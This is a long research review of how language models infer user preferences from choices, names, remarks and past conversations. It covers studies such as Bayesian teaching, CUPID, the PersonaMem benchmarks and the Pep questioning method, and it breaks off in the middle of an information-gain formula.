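Asking Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step raised its score only to 39%. Current models might do much better, since companies now train many of them to reason at length before answering, and writing out the arithmetic can solve much of this task. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to such models. Their results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so the 37% figure may not hold for assistants in late 2026.

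### Teaching a model to make good guesses

Qiu and colleagues then tried to teach three of the smaller models to learn from choices by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the desired behavior. The examples were 6,240 five-round conversations, and training took about an hour per model on four high-end processors.

One version of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight. Another learned from the Bayesian Assistant, which made the best guess the evidence allowed and so was often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The researchers call this second method Bayesian teaching. They trained both versions only on flights, then tested them on flights, hotels and a simulated online shop with real products. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

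| Task | Model | Original | Trained on right answers | Trained on best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
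| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The worked example suggests why a model can learn more from guesses than from right answers. After the first choice, price and stops are tied. Two users with exactly this history may want different flights next, because one cares about price and the other about stops. Training on the right answers gives the model a different recommendation for each user, with nothing in the conversation to explain the difference. The Bayesian Assistant makes the same recommendation to both users, so there is a consistent rule to learn. With enough examples, the right answers should teach the same rule on average, although the researchers saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples.

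The Bayesian Assistant's mistakes are useful for training because they are the answers a sensible assistant would have given at that point. Occasional mistakes alone don't explain the benefit, since Gemma reached only 45% on flights when random wrong answers replaced 40% of the right ones in its training data.

The transfer to shopping is impressive because the models had to apply what they learned from numerical features to product descriptions, but it was incomplete. Gemma rose from 54% to 73%, while a version trained directly on shopping reached 84%. For Qwen, the advantage of best guesses over right answers in shopping was not statistically significant. In the hotel and shopping tasks, as in the flight task, the user repeatedly picks from a few options and the assistant sees each pick. A model that has learned to use this kind of feedback may be no better at noticing a hint in an ordinary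 conversation.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the same fine-tuned models to see what the training had changed. They report mainly on Gemma 2 9B. In their tests, the version trained on best guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. The original model agreed at about the rate expected by chance.

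The researchers used probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a piece of information from a language model's internal activity. In the middle layers of both fine-tuned versions, probes could partly recover the probabilities that the Bayesian Assistant would assign to the user's preferences. The probes were more accurate on the version trained on best guesses, and couldn't recover the probabilities from the original model.

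A model could still contain the right probabilities and not use them. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the recovered probabilities into the Bayesian Assistant's procedure for choosing a flight. The version trained on best guesses did about as well as its probabilities allowed. The version trained on right answers did worse than its probabilities allowed, so it had inferred more about the user than it applied. Copying the better beliefs into this version improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the other version. Bayesian teaching seems to have improved both the model's inferences and its use of them.

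### Checking a guess against more evidence

An assistant can also guard against a bad inference without fine-tuning, by testing it. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) argue in *PREDICT* that language models infer preferences that are too broad and generic. In their method, GPT-4o compares its own attempt at a task with what the user did, proposes preferences that would explain the difference, and splits each one into its parts. The method then scores each part against several examples of the user's behavior, from −2 if an example strongly contradicts it to +2 if an example strongly confirms it, and drops any part that averages below 0.25.

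In the worked flight example, the first choice might suggest that the user "wants cheap flights with few stops". PREDICT would split this into two preferences, one for cheap flights and one for few stops. If the second choice strongly contradicted the preference for few stops, its score would average zero and PREDICT would drop it, but keep the preference for cheap flights. Bayes' rule still leaves an 11% chance that the user cares most about stops.

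In email and summary writing, PREDICT did 41% better than an earlier method called CIPHER, with GPT-4o simulating the user. That figure reflects all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed. The check also needs at least two examples before it can discard anything, and an assistant may not have two for a new user.

### Guessing who the user is

When a model has little information about a user, it may guess what kind of person the user is and then what such people like. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested how much a first name leads models to make such guesses. They put 900 popular names from 30 countries into an instruction such as "My name is Maria", and asked five models general questions about food, clothing and traditions. A language model then judged whether each answer assumed a particular culture. It agreed with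 human reviewers 91% of the time.

A user's name is a realistic cue. Pawar and colleagues report that OpenAI found it to be the most common single item in ChatGPT's stored memories.

Including a name usually changed the answers only slightly. For clothing, the share of answers that assumed the culture associated with the name was about 0.1% when the name was left out and 5% when it was included. For traditions, the share rose from about 6% to 10%. The effect was much larger for some countries, including Japan, Korea and India, where it was 20 to 35 percentage points.

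A name common in several countries is an ambiguous cue. For users called Maria, 11.5% of answers leaned toward Mexico, 9.1% toward the United States, 9.0% toward Italy, 3.0% toward Brazil and 0.8% toward Portugal. A Portuguese Maria was therefore about 14 times as likely to get answers that leaned toward Mexico as toward Portugal.

Population can't explain why Mexico comes so far ahead. It could justify choosing Mexico over Portugal, which has less than a tenth as many people, but Brazil has more people than Mexico, and Maria is an extremely common name there too. Pawar and colleagues think the models favor cultures that are prominent in their training data. If so, the models' guesses don't match even group averages.

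*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied what models infer about users from their remarks instead of their names. Simulated users asked for advice over six rounds and mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations, every item was stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup with Asian users or clothing design with women. In others, the items were neutral, such as bread or watching movies. The researchers used probes to find out which group each of three small open models associated with the user.

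For Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations full of items associated with Asian people. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 0% to 24.6%.

The models rarely revealed this guess when the user asked about it directly. Asked "What is my race?", they named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of conversations. But the guess could still appear in other answers. After a conversation that mentioned items associated with Asian people, Llama wrote a story about the user attending "a cultural festival from my culture" and included Korean street food and K-pop.

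The 98.8% is the share of conversations in which a probe classified the user as Asian, so we can't treat it as Gemma's confidence that the user is Asian. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of users are Asian and that they are three times as likely as others to call miso soup a favorite. A careful observer who read that remark would raise the probability that the user is Asian from 6% to 16%. Five more independent remarks, each as informative, would raise it to 98%.

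But such remarks are not independent. Someone who loves Japanese food may mention miso soup, green tea and sushi whatever their ancestry, so after the first remark, the others add little evidence about ancestry. An assistant that treats each remark as independent evidence will become far too confident. The experiment makes this mistake especially easy because all six remarks fit the same stereotype, which would be unusual in a real conversation.

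### When the user has already said

Neplenbroek and colleagues also had users state their identity in the opening message and then mention items associated with a different group. The right inference is clear in this case, because once a man says he is a man, his interest in clothing design is no longer evidence about his gender.

Stating an identity usually weakened the stereotyped guess but didn't always remove it. Probes showed Llama assigning the wrong gender to as many as 38.6% of users in some groups. Gemma did worse, with internal activity that matched the stereotype more often than the user's stated identity for non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. The stereotyped gender appeared in an additional 8% to 26% of Gemma's answers to requests for advice, recommendations or stories.

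The experiment shows that a user can't rely on having mentioned something once. It doesn't quite test whether a correction works, because the user spoke first and the misleading remarks came afterwards. Someone who objects to a wrong assumption may have more success, since the objection is recent and plainly about the assumption.

The researchers could largely fix the problem by adjusting the models' internal activity toward the identity the user had stated. The models then treated the stated group as the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations and, for many groups, in every conversation. When the user had stated no identity, the researchers had less success pushing the models toward having no opinion about it. The models' stories and recommendations then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Correcting a model's guess with stated information seems easier than stopping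 it from guessing.

### Whether the model is guessing an identity at all

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that models simply decide what group a user belongs to and treat them accordingly. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The requests indicated that the user was Black or white, and male or female, through a name, an earlier conversation, an explicit label or, for race only, dialect.

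How the answers changed depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signaled. If a model first inferred the group and then acted on it, every cue for the same group should have changed the answers in a similar way. The changes were only moderately similar across different types of cue, with an average correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect correlation). When the type of cue was the same and only the race differed, the correlation was 0.98.

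On average, responses to Black and white users showed almost no difference when names signaled race, but they often differed when dialect or explicit labels did. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favorable answers with some cues and less favorable answers with others. Tonneau and colleagues attribute part of this variation to the wording that comes with a cue. A request in a different dialect contains different words, and a model may respond to those words without inferring anything about who wrote them.

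These results don't contradict the findings on names and food. A model that suggests different recipes to Maria and Mark might still give them the same yes-or-no answer about unpaid overtime. But the results do make it risky to generalize from one kind of cue. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues give the same warning in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* after comparing six cues in seven models, although they found the cues' effects to be highly correlated overall.

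### When a guess from averages is fair

Guessing from averages is sometimes sensible. In a cold start, for example, an assistant can reasonably assume that people would rather pay less. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences about flights and then choose some, and most wanted cheaper flights. The original Gemma 2 9B was right about 60% of the time for artificial users with the preferences these people had stated, compared with 37% across all 624 possible users.

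The assumption causes problems when a model doesn't revise it in response to evidence. In a version of the test where the answers always followed from people's stated preferences, the original Gemma began ahead of the fine-tuned versions, but it got worse as it saw more choices, and the version trained on best guesses overtook it. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes models without such training as falling back on rules like "everyone wants the cheapest option" instead of working out what the particular user wants.

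The original Gemma was less accurate the further a user's preferences were from its initial assumptions, while the version trained on best guesses showed no such decline. If an assistant's assumptions suit 60% of users, the same 40% get bad advice each time. For example, a traveler who prefers long layovers will get bad advice on every trip.

The Bayesian Assistant has a related weakness with real people. It treats a choice as either compatible or incompatible with a set of preferences, but people chose the flight that best matched their own stated preferences only about 60% of the time. A careless choice can therefore make it discount the user's actual preferences too heavily. With human users, the models trained on its guesses were more accurate than it was.

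Guessing a user's preference from their likely demographic group is usually less reliable than guessing from what most people want, because it takes two uncertain steps. Suppose a name makes it 70% likely that a user belongs to some group, and 60% of that group like spicy food, compared with 40% of everyone else. The chance that this user likes spicy food is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. One remark about a meal they enjoyed would probably be better evidence.

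In some tasks, an assistant shouldn't use a group average even when it is accurate. If women in a profession earn less than men, an assistant could predict a woman's salary better by taking her gender into account. But if she asks what salary to request, and the assistant suggests less because she is a woman, it helps preserve the pay gap. Tonneau and colleagues chose questions for which race and gender should make no difference to a good answer, so the assistant has no preference to infer from either.

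It also matters whether the user can see the guess. If an assistant lists the cheapest flight first and says it sorted by price, the user can ask for a different order. But if someone named Maria asks for dinner ideas and gets three Mexican recipes, she can't tell that her name influenced the suggestions.

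## Signals scattered through earlier conversations

In the flight test, the assistant sees all of the user's choices together, just before it makes a recommendation. But someone who has used an assistant for months has left evidence of their preferences across dozens of conversations, most of them about other topics.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who asks an assistant to improve the writing in papers. The researcher wants papers with Dr. Chen to focus on classical methods, because the two have disagreed about methods before, and papers with Dr. Park to focus on computational methods, which Dr. Park favors. The assistant can learn these preferences only from how the researcher reacts to its drafts.

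When the researcher starts another paper with Dr. Chen, the assistant has to find the earlier conversations about Dr. Chen and infer from the researcher's corrections what was wrong with those drafts. It also has to decide whether the same preference applies to the new paper, since the researcher may have settled the disagreement by now. Then it has to write a draft that satisfies the preference.

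### Learning from corrections

CUPID is a benchmark of 756 such histories, each with eight past conversations and a new request. Language models invented the 252 users and played both sides of the conversations. The simulated user starts each conversation by mentioning what matters in the situation, such as Dr. Chen's name. It then criticizes each draft, hinting at what it wants, until a draft fully satisfies it. The preferences are more elaborate than "I avoid spicy foods". For example, one user wants instructions divided into small numbered steps, with a check after every major section.

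In a third of the histories, which Kim and colleagues call "consistent", at least one past conversation involves the same situation and preference as the new request. The "contrastive" third also includes a conversation in which the user wanted the opposite in another situation, as with Dr. Park. In the "changing" third, the user previously wanted the opposite in the *same* situation and has since changed their mind.

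The models first had to write down the preference behind the new request. GPT-4o split both the real preference and the model's version into separate points and compared them. Precision is the share of the model's points that are in the real preference, and recall is the share of the real preference's points that the model found. If the researcher wants three things in a paper with Dr. Chen, and a model lists four, two of them right, its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. The best of the ten models scored slightly lower than this.

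The models also responded to the new request, and GPT-4o graded how well each response satisfied the preference on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how results changed when the models received only the relevant conversations instead of all eight. The last column shows the results when they received the preference itself.

| Model | Precision (%): all → relevant | Recall (%): all → relevant | Response: all → relevant → preference given |
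|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1 → 69.6 | 64.6 → 84.5 | 7.2 → 8.6 → 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0 → 62.8 | 59.5 → 81.2 | 7.7 → 9.0 → 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.9 → 62.8 | 56.9 → 81.6 | 5.8 → 8.1 → 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40.1 → 62.6 | 63.5 → 83.1 | 6.5 → 7.8 → 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.8 → 59.5 | 53.7 → 76.0 | 6.5 → 7.6 → 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 → 57.1 | 52.1 → 77.7 | 6.5 → 7.8 → 9.2 |
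| o3-mini | 33.6 → 48.9 | 47.9 → 68.7 | 6.8 → 8.1 → 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.8 → 60.4 | 44.9 → 77.1 | 6.1 → 7.3 → 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2 → 58.4 | 45.1 → 77.4 | 4.9 → 7.0 → 8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 46.8 | 30.7 → 59.8 | 4.8 → 6.1 → 7.4 |

With the full history, no model exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall, even though the eight conversations total only about 6,000 words. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

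### How much of the problem is search

Every model did better when given only the relevant conversations. Average precision rose from 37% to 59%, and average recall from 52% to 77%. But even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's precision stayed just under 70%, so almost a third of what it listed wasn't part of the preference.

The ten models' average response score is 6.3 with the full history, 7.7 with the relevant conversations and 9.1 with the preference itself. Models seem to lose about as many points in finding the right conversations (1.5) as in drawing the right conclusion from them (1.4). They lose less than one point in applying a known preference.

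The label "search" is slightly too narrow for the first of these gaps. The relevant conversations were those that shared the *current* preference, so selecting them also removed any that showed an outdated one. A search tool that found every conversation about Dr. Chen would return the outdated ones too, and the model would still have to decide which to believe.

We also don't know how well a careful person would do. Kim and colleagues had two people check whether the users' messages expressed each preference, and revised about 9% of the histories as a result. But the checkers already knew the preference, and recognizing a known preference in someone's complaints is easier than inferring it, so we can't assume that a perfect reader would score 100%.

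Models that were better at inferring preferences also tended to write better responses, with a correlation of 0.764. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could save money by running only the inference test. This seems risky for judging an individual model, because the correlation comes from just ten averages and some models ranked quite differently on the two tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth at inference but eighth at writing responses, while o3-mini came seventh at inference and third at writing responses. The correlation doesn't show that better inference leads to better responses, since a more capable model would probably do better at both. The last column of the table is stronger evidence that inference matters, because seven of the ten models scored above 9 once they had the preference.

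### The pull of recent conversations

Eight of the ten models inferred preferences best from histories in which the user's preference changed, even though a change should make a history harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward recent conversations. The conversations that show the current preference come after those that show the old one, so they tend to be near the end of the history. Across the benchmark, the models did better when the relevant conversations came late.

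A model could therefore do well on changing histories without detecting the change. If the researcher's last three conversations were about papers with Dr. Park, the same behavior would lead the model to write the wrong draft for Dr. Chen.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the best models at inference overall, did better on consistent histories than on changing ones. Perhaps they give more weight to the situation and less to the date. Recency is still useful evidence, because people's latest preferences are more likely to still hold, but it should be decisive only between conversations about the same situation.

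### Borrowed and invented preferences

Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst inferences from DeepSeek-R1 and 50 from Llama 3.1 405B. In 86% of DeepSeek-R1's errors, the model had taken a preference from the wrong situation, as if it had written Dr. Chen's paper to suit Dr. Park. Llama did this in 40% of its errors. In another 50%, it only repeated the request or listed what anyone would expect from such a task. Preferences with no clear basis in the history were rare in these samples, making up 2% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and 4% of Llama's.

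Models can also take a preference from the wrong person. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 users who reveal preferences in passing while asking for help with everyday tasks, such as polishing an email about dinner. It reports overall accuracy of 37% to 48% for six OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and the Chat, mini and nano versions of GPT-5). Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

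Accuracy was 42% for users' own preferences, but only 17.5% when the models had to distinguish those preferences from someone else's. For example, if a user asks an assistant to translate a message from a friend who loves sushi, the assistant may start recommending sushi to the user.

The models also did better when a preference matched a stereotype about the user. They were right 49% of the time for stereotypical preferences, 42% for neutral ones and 33% for preferences that went against the stereotype. As with the earlier findings on names and miso soup, models seem to fall back on stereotypes when the evidence is hard to interpret. Some of their correct answers therefore probably depended little on the user's conversations.

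*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models make up personal facts, by giving them small tasks that required a fact the user had never shared. GPT-5.5 scored 89% with the user's whole history in its prompt, but 66% when it used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to search the history in files. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47% with the whole history and 72% with a short summary.

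The same model can be much more or less likely to make things up depending on how it receives the history, and a shorter version isn't always worse. One possible reason for GPT-5.5's lower score with Codex is that a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the fact is missing, so the model may be slower to conclude that it is.

### Stated and implied preferences

Following a preference over a long conversation can be difficult even when the user has stated it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with PrefEval, a benchmark with 3,000 preferences and conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The one-sentence reminder that helped Gemini 1.5 Pro so much was tested on this benchmark. PrefEval also includes implied preferences, but they are fairly obvious. In one example, the user says that documentaries don't really interest them and asks for a comedy or a thriller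 instead.

In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had simulated users express the same preference in four ways, to compare stated preferences with much subtler ones. For example, a user who finds the gym monotonous and would rather dance can say so directly, mention it during a conversation about something related, or imply it by wondering how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. In the least explicit version, the evidence is spread over several conversations, in which the user is willing to try the gym, later admits they can't stick to it, and finally joins a dance class and feels great. The assistant then has to suggest ways to stay active.

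The benchmark has 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. The seven models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4 graded their answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best with direct statements, worse with passing mentions and worst with the two implied forms, which were about equally difficult. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did best with direct statements, but showed no clear differences among the other three forms. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no consistent decline. Guo and colleagues suspect that the weaker models seldom use preferences in open-ended answers, however the user expresses them, so a steady score may reflect this failure.

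Guo and colleagues tested whether people could infer the implied preferences, since a low score would mean little if nobody could. They gave human testers only the relevant conversations, followed by a multiple-choice question. The testers answered correctly 98% of the time when the user had implied the preference through style, and 96% when it emerged from experiences over several conversations.

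Some of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions can be answered from the options alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56% correctly without seeing any conversation, against 25% for random guessing. For example, if a user dislikes the gym, three of the options may be gym workouts, so the fourth stands out. If the human testers could guess equally well, a score of 96% would mean that they inferred the preference about 91% of the time.

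A true-or-false version provides better evidence because it shows one option at a time. Gemini scored 55% without the conversation, close to the 50% expected by chance, and at least 95% with it. Even a small model can infer the implied preferences when given only the right conversations.

In CUPID, by contrast, models made many mistakes even when given only the relevant conversations, probably because they had to describe a detailed preference themselves, while Gemini only had to recognize whether an option suited the user. An assistant has to write its own answers, so CUPID is probably the better guide to how it will perform.

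### Whether long histories are the problem

Guo and colleagues also added unrelated conversations to the histories. GPT-5's scores fell at every step as the total length grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At 142,000 tokens, they fell further when more of the unrelated material came after the evidence, so the distance between the evidence and the request matters too.

*PersonaMem-v2* seems to contradict this. Jiang and colleagues shortened histories from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens by removing unrelated conversations about coding and mathematics, but found no significant improvement. They conclude that reasoning, rather than length, is the main obstacle.

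Both results could be right. The shortest histories in the test by Guo and colleagues contained almost nothing except conversations about the user, while the shortened histories in *PersonaMem-v2* still contained 32,000 tokens of such conversations. When someone asks about dinner, a model can probably ignore a debugging session more easily than a conversation about what the same user cooked for somebody else. This would also explain why the models in CUPID struggled with histories of only about 8,000 tokens.

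Guo and colleagues tried several remedies. At 142,000 tokens, reminding GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini to recall the user's preferences worked about as well as showing sample answers or retrieving the five most similar passages from the history, and it was the cheapest. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped both models most.

Retrieval by similarity works less well when the user has only hinted at a preference. In a smaller experiment, Qwen3-235B with this kind of retrieval scored 4.5 out of 5 for awareness of directly stated preferences but 3.7 for preferences that emerged from experiences. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts and stores facts about the user, it scored 4.5 and 4.3. Some of Mem0's advantage may come from GPT-5 mini, which processed the memories and so did part of the inference for Qwen.

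### When the evidence looks nothing like the request

Searching by similarity can still find the gym conversations when the user asks about exercise, but sometimes the evidence and the request share no obvious words or topics. Guo and colleagues describe a woman who likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional makeup, and expect an assistant to infer that she prefers independent films to formulaic blockbusters. Models did worse on preferences of this kind. But the inference is only a guess, since many people with adventurous taste in food also enjoy predictable films.

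*VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. In one task, a user who has chatted about work and hobbies later asks for help after an upsetting event. The model has to infer the user's personality from the earlier chats and respond with a way of managing emotions that suits it. In the other task, the model has to judge whether a user's job matches the interests their hobbies suggest, according to a standard theory of vocational interests.

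The table gives average accuracy. The first five rows cover six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The last row covers six smaller Qwen3, Llama and Ministral models that the researchers fine-tuned on the tasks.

| What the model had | Suitable emotional strategy | Job matches interests |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
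| Summary of the user | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Passages with similar words | 21.5% | 55.5% |
| Passages with similar meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 18.0% | 84.0% |

Nothing helped much on the emotional task. With a summary, each model got only three or four more of the 128 test cases right than with no history. Fine-tuned models sounded more like the reference answers but chose the right strategy less often.

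The models' main difficulty was connecting a personality to the kind of help that suits it, not identifying the personality. When the researchers supplied the personality to two fine-tuned models, accuracy was still only 21% to 22%. Training models on worked explanations that led from the personality to the strategy raised accuracy by 44 points.

That rule is also the benchmark's weak point. It comes from psychological research on which strategies suit which traits on average, but the benchmark uses it to decide which answer is right for each invented user. A model that ignores the rule may still comfort a real person well. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe such rules as weak priors that shouldn't override what a user says. The job task doesn't measure a preference, since people can have a job that doesn't match their hobbies and want to keep it. VIBE-Bench gives stronger support for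 the claim that similarity search helps little when the evidence and the request concern different things.

### What a stored summary keeps

An assistant can also keep a summary of the user instead of rereading every conversation. In CUPID, summaries of past conversations raised Mistral 7B's inference score by 13 points but barely helped the strong models, and slightly hurt those trained to reason. Most of the improvement was in recall, so the summaries helped weaker models more with noticing preferences than with choosing the relevant ones.

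*PersonaMem-v2* trained Qwen3-4B, a very small model, to keep notes of about 2,000 tokens on each user. The model answered 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 46% for GPT-5-Chat, which read the conversations. However, Qwen3-4B had trained on 18,000 questions from the same source, so it may have learned the benchmark's style as well as how to understand users.

*PersonaMem-v3*, which appeared in August 2026, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest models in any of these studies. Its histories average about 400,000 tokens and combine chatbot conversations with simulated social media activity. The best overall score was 53.7%, for Opus 4.8 searching the files with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The overall score is a poor measure of inference because it also covers ranking posts and replying to friends. On more relevant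 tests, scores ranged from 57% to 80% for keeping up with changed preferences and from 42% to 66% for serving a user's hidden motives.

The hidden motives deserve some skepticism. Jiang and colleagues started from real activity on Meta's platforms, but to protect privacy, they sampled each user's record from the pooled activity of about ten people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 then helped infer the motives, mostly from hashtags. The answer key is therefore partly a language model's interpretation of composite users, and GPT-5.5 with Codex also scored highest on this test.

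Whether those motives are real matters less for the comparison between summaries and full histories. GPT-5.5 scored 58% on ordinary personalized requests with a summary and 47% with the whole history, even though the summary used about a hundredth as many tokens. But when users vaguely described an old post and asked the model to find it, GPT-5.5 scored 6% with the summary and 49% with the whole history. It scored 56% on these requests when it searched the files with Codex, which used about 138,000 tokens per request, compared with 3,200 for the summary.

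## Preferences spread over many attributes

Someone who asks for a hotel may care about price, noise, the walk to the station and breakfast. An assistant can learn three of these preferences and still recommend a bad hotel because it missed the fourth.

In the notation of Li and colleagues, a preference profile P is a set of triples of attribute θ, preferred value v and weight w:

P = {(θ₁, v₁, w₁), …, (θₙ, vₙ, wₙ)}

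A response r gets a grade g of up to 5 on each attribute, and its alignment score is the weighted sum:

PrefAlign(r, P) = w₁ × g₁(r, v₁) + … + wₙ × gₙ(r, vₙ)

With this formula, adding preferences doesn't by itself change the score. An assistant that averages 4 on every attribute will average 4 overall, whether the user cares about one attribute or ten. Tsaknakis and colleagues count a response as a success only if it satisfies every preference, so each additional preference is another chance to fail. As preferences are added, the same assistant's score could therefore stay level on the first benchmark and fall on the second.

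The assistant has more preferences to satisfy, doesn't know which attributes matter, and may also have to make trade-offs. If no option is good in every respect, it has to decide how much of one attribute to give up for another. To do that, it needs to know how much each attribute matters to the user, as well as what the user prefers for each one.

### The cost of each extra preference

In Tsaknakis and colleagues' question-answering task, average success falls from 82% with one preference to 67% with two and 62% with three. We should expect some decline with this scoring, so the drop is not necessarily evidence that models struggle with several preferences at once.

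GPT-4o-mini, for example, satisfied restaurant users who had one preference 90% of the time. If each added preference were just as easy to satisfy and independent of the others, it would satisfy two preferences 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and three 73% of the time. Tsaknakis and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their published results allow it. The table applies the calculation to each model in each topic, then averages across the four models.

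| Topic | One preference | Two: expected | Two: actual | Three: expected | Three: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 95% | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 69% | 76% | 58% | 81% |
| Pets | 86% | 74% | 76% | 64% | 69% |
| Shopping | 62% | 39% | 42% | 25% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 83% | 69% | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Average | 82% | 69% | 67% | 59% | 62% |

The averages are very close to what all-or-nothing scoring alone would produce. In the summarization task, success similarly falls from 77% with two preferences to 70% with three, close to the 68% predicted by the same reasoning. A user with three preferences does get worse service than a user with one, but there is no sign in these results that the models handle each preference less well when there are more of them.

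Restaurants are the exception, as all four models did worse than expected with two preferences. GPT-4o-mini, for example, succeeded 40% of the time instead of the expected 81%. Two restaurant preferences may be hard to satisfy together because few places can fit both a rule about food and one about price or atmosphere. In the other four topics, the models did slightly better than expected, averaging 73% with two preferences (69% expected) and 68% with three (60% expected).

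The restaurant result could also be bad luck. All four models faced the same ten users, so a few difficult ones would lower every model's score. If each user is either easy or impossible, a success rate near 70% could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low because of which users the researchers generated.

The users in the three conditions may also differ in difficulty. GPT-4o-mini's success rate in personal finance rose from 67% with two preferences to 87% with three, which is hard to explain if the third preference only made the same task harder.

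Some users may have several difficult preferences while others have none, and one answer may reveal two preferences at once. Both would raise success above the figures calculated by assuming independence. The ten-turn limit would lower success, because an assistant has to fit more questions into the same conversation. It probably had little effect, since the average stopping turns imply that successful runs took about 2.8 turns with one preference, 3.8 with two and 3.9 with three. Assistants could still have real difficulty handling several preferences if the other effects happened to cancel it out.

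### Narrowing down a long list

In these tests, the assistant also has to find out which attributes matter to the user. Tsaknakis and colleagues compare this search to Tversky and Sattath's preference trees, a model of how people choose among options. Someone choosing a restaurant might first decide on Indian food, then on somewhere cheap, and continue until one restaurant is left. Options on the same branch share features, so each decision eliminates a whole group, such as every other cuisine.

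A user can have preferences about many attributes at once. Someone who avoids spicy food may also want a quiet table and a low price, and even detailed questions about food won't tell the assistant about the other two. Asking about broad categories first therefore works less well here than in 20 Questions, where an object that is an animal can't also be a landmark.

Pep, a method Bose and colleagues published in February 2026, instead uses the fact that some preferences tend to occur together, and it asks five questions. Finding a user's preferences may be somewhat easier than a list of 20 to 30 possible attributes suggests, because Bose and colleagues assume about 15 attributes per problem when they calculate the size of their model. Five random questions would miss all three of a user's preferences about a quarter of the time with 15 attributes, and half the time with 25.

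Before it meets the user, Pep learns from the complete profiles of other users. For each attribute, it fits a small statistical model that predicts a user's value from their values on other attributes:

v = β · z + ε

Here z records which other attributes the user has answered questions about and the answers, β contains weights learned from earlier users, and ε is random error. Pep has about 10,000 of these weights in total, while the language models that Bose and colleagues compare it with have 8 billion parameters.

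For each new user, Pep starts from the values typical for the task. It asks about one attribute and receives a number from 1 to 5, or "no preference". It then updates its predictions for every attribute it hasn't asked about and uses them to choose the next question. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

Bose and colleagues also tried a version that sorts users into types. It did worse, but it makes the Bayesian update easier to see. In an invented example, suppose half of users are formal and half casual, and that 90% of formal users and 20% of casual users dislike a conversational tone. If a user says they dislike it, the probability that they are formal rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

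Suppose also that 80% of formal users and 10% of casual users want formal definitions. The user's answer about tone then raises the probability that they want formal definitions from 45% to 67%, even though Pep has not asked about definitions.

Pep has two main ways to choose its next question. It can ask about the attribute whose value it is least sure of, or it can ask the question with the highest information gain:

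gain = H(before) − average H(after)

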